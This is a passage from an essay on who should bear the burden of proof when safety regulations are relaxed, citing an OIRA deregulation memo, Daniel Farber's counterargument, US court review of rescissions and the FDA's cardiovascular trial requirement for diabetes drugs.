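In the example with 100 and 110 accidents, whichever side has the burden of proof will lose, because the data are consistent with anything from a 16 percent decrease in accidents to a 44 percent increase. The applicant can't show that dropping the rule is acceptable when accidents might rise by that much, and the rule's defenders can't show that it does any good when accidents might fall without it.

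The argument for placing the burden of proof on the applicant is that it usually has the best data, controls the technology and gains from the relaxation, while other people may bear the risk. EASA took this approach to single-pilot airliners, while the FAA once did the reverse for some business jets.

Supporters of deregulation reply that many existing rules never had to pass such a test. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews federal rules, makes this case in an October 2025 memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*. OIRA points out that agencies adopt rules based on forecasts, and argues that an agency has a powerful case for repeal if experience shows that a rule costs more than it is worth. It also says that deregulation itself has benefits, such as greater freedom. The memo gives OIRA at most 28 days to review most deregulatory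 actions, instead of the usual 90.

The office is right about forecasts, but repealing a rule also relies on a forecast of what will happen without it. The law professor Daniel Farber argues in *The Case Against Rollback Exceptionalism* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that regulation and deregulation should face the same test. He adds that rules can also increase freedom, for instance by reducing pollution so that people with asthma can leave their homes.

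US courts already review a decision to rescind a rule in the same way as a decision to issue one. The Supreme Court held this in a 1983 case about a car safety standard, and said that an agency that changes course must provide a "reasoned analysis". The court did not require statistical proof, and a regulator can give good reasons for a decision without having run an experiment.

Treating old and new rules alike means that regulators should sometimes have to justify keeping an old rule. The FDA's requirement for diabetes drugs produced the evidence for relaxing it, although the agency had not designed it as an experiment. Companies ran large trials to comply, and according to an FDA official, these showed that the new drugs did not cause excess heart disease caused by blocked blood flow. In 2020 the agency proposed replacing the fixed requirement. The American College of Cardiology's *2020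 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) says that further monitoring would instead depend on any warning signs in the trials before approval.

Most safety rules don't produce such evidence, so regulators have to collect it deliberately. Where a mistake could kill people or would be hard to reverse, it would be fair to make the applicant show that relaxing the rule is acceptable. Where a mistake would do little harm and the change can be reversed, the regulator should have to explain why it won't allow a trial. If a trial has run long enough to detect a meaningful benefit from the rule and found none, those who want to keep the rule should have to justify it.
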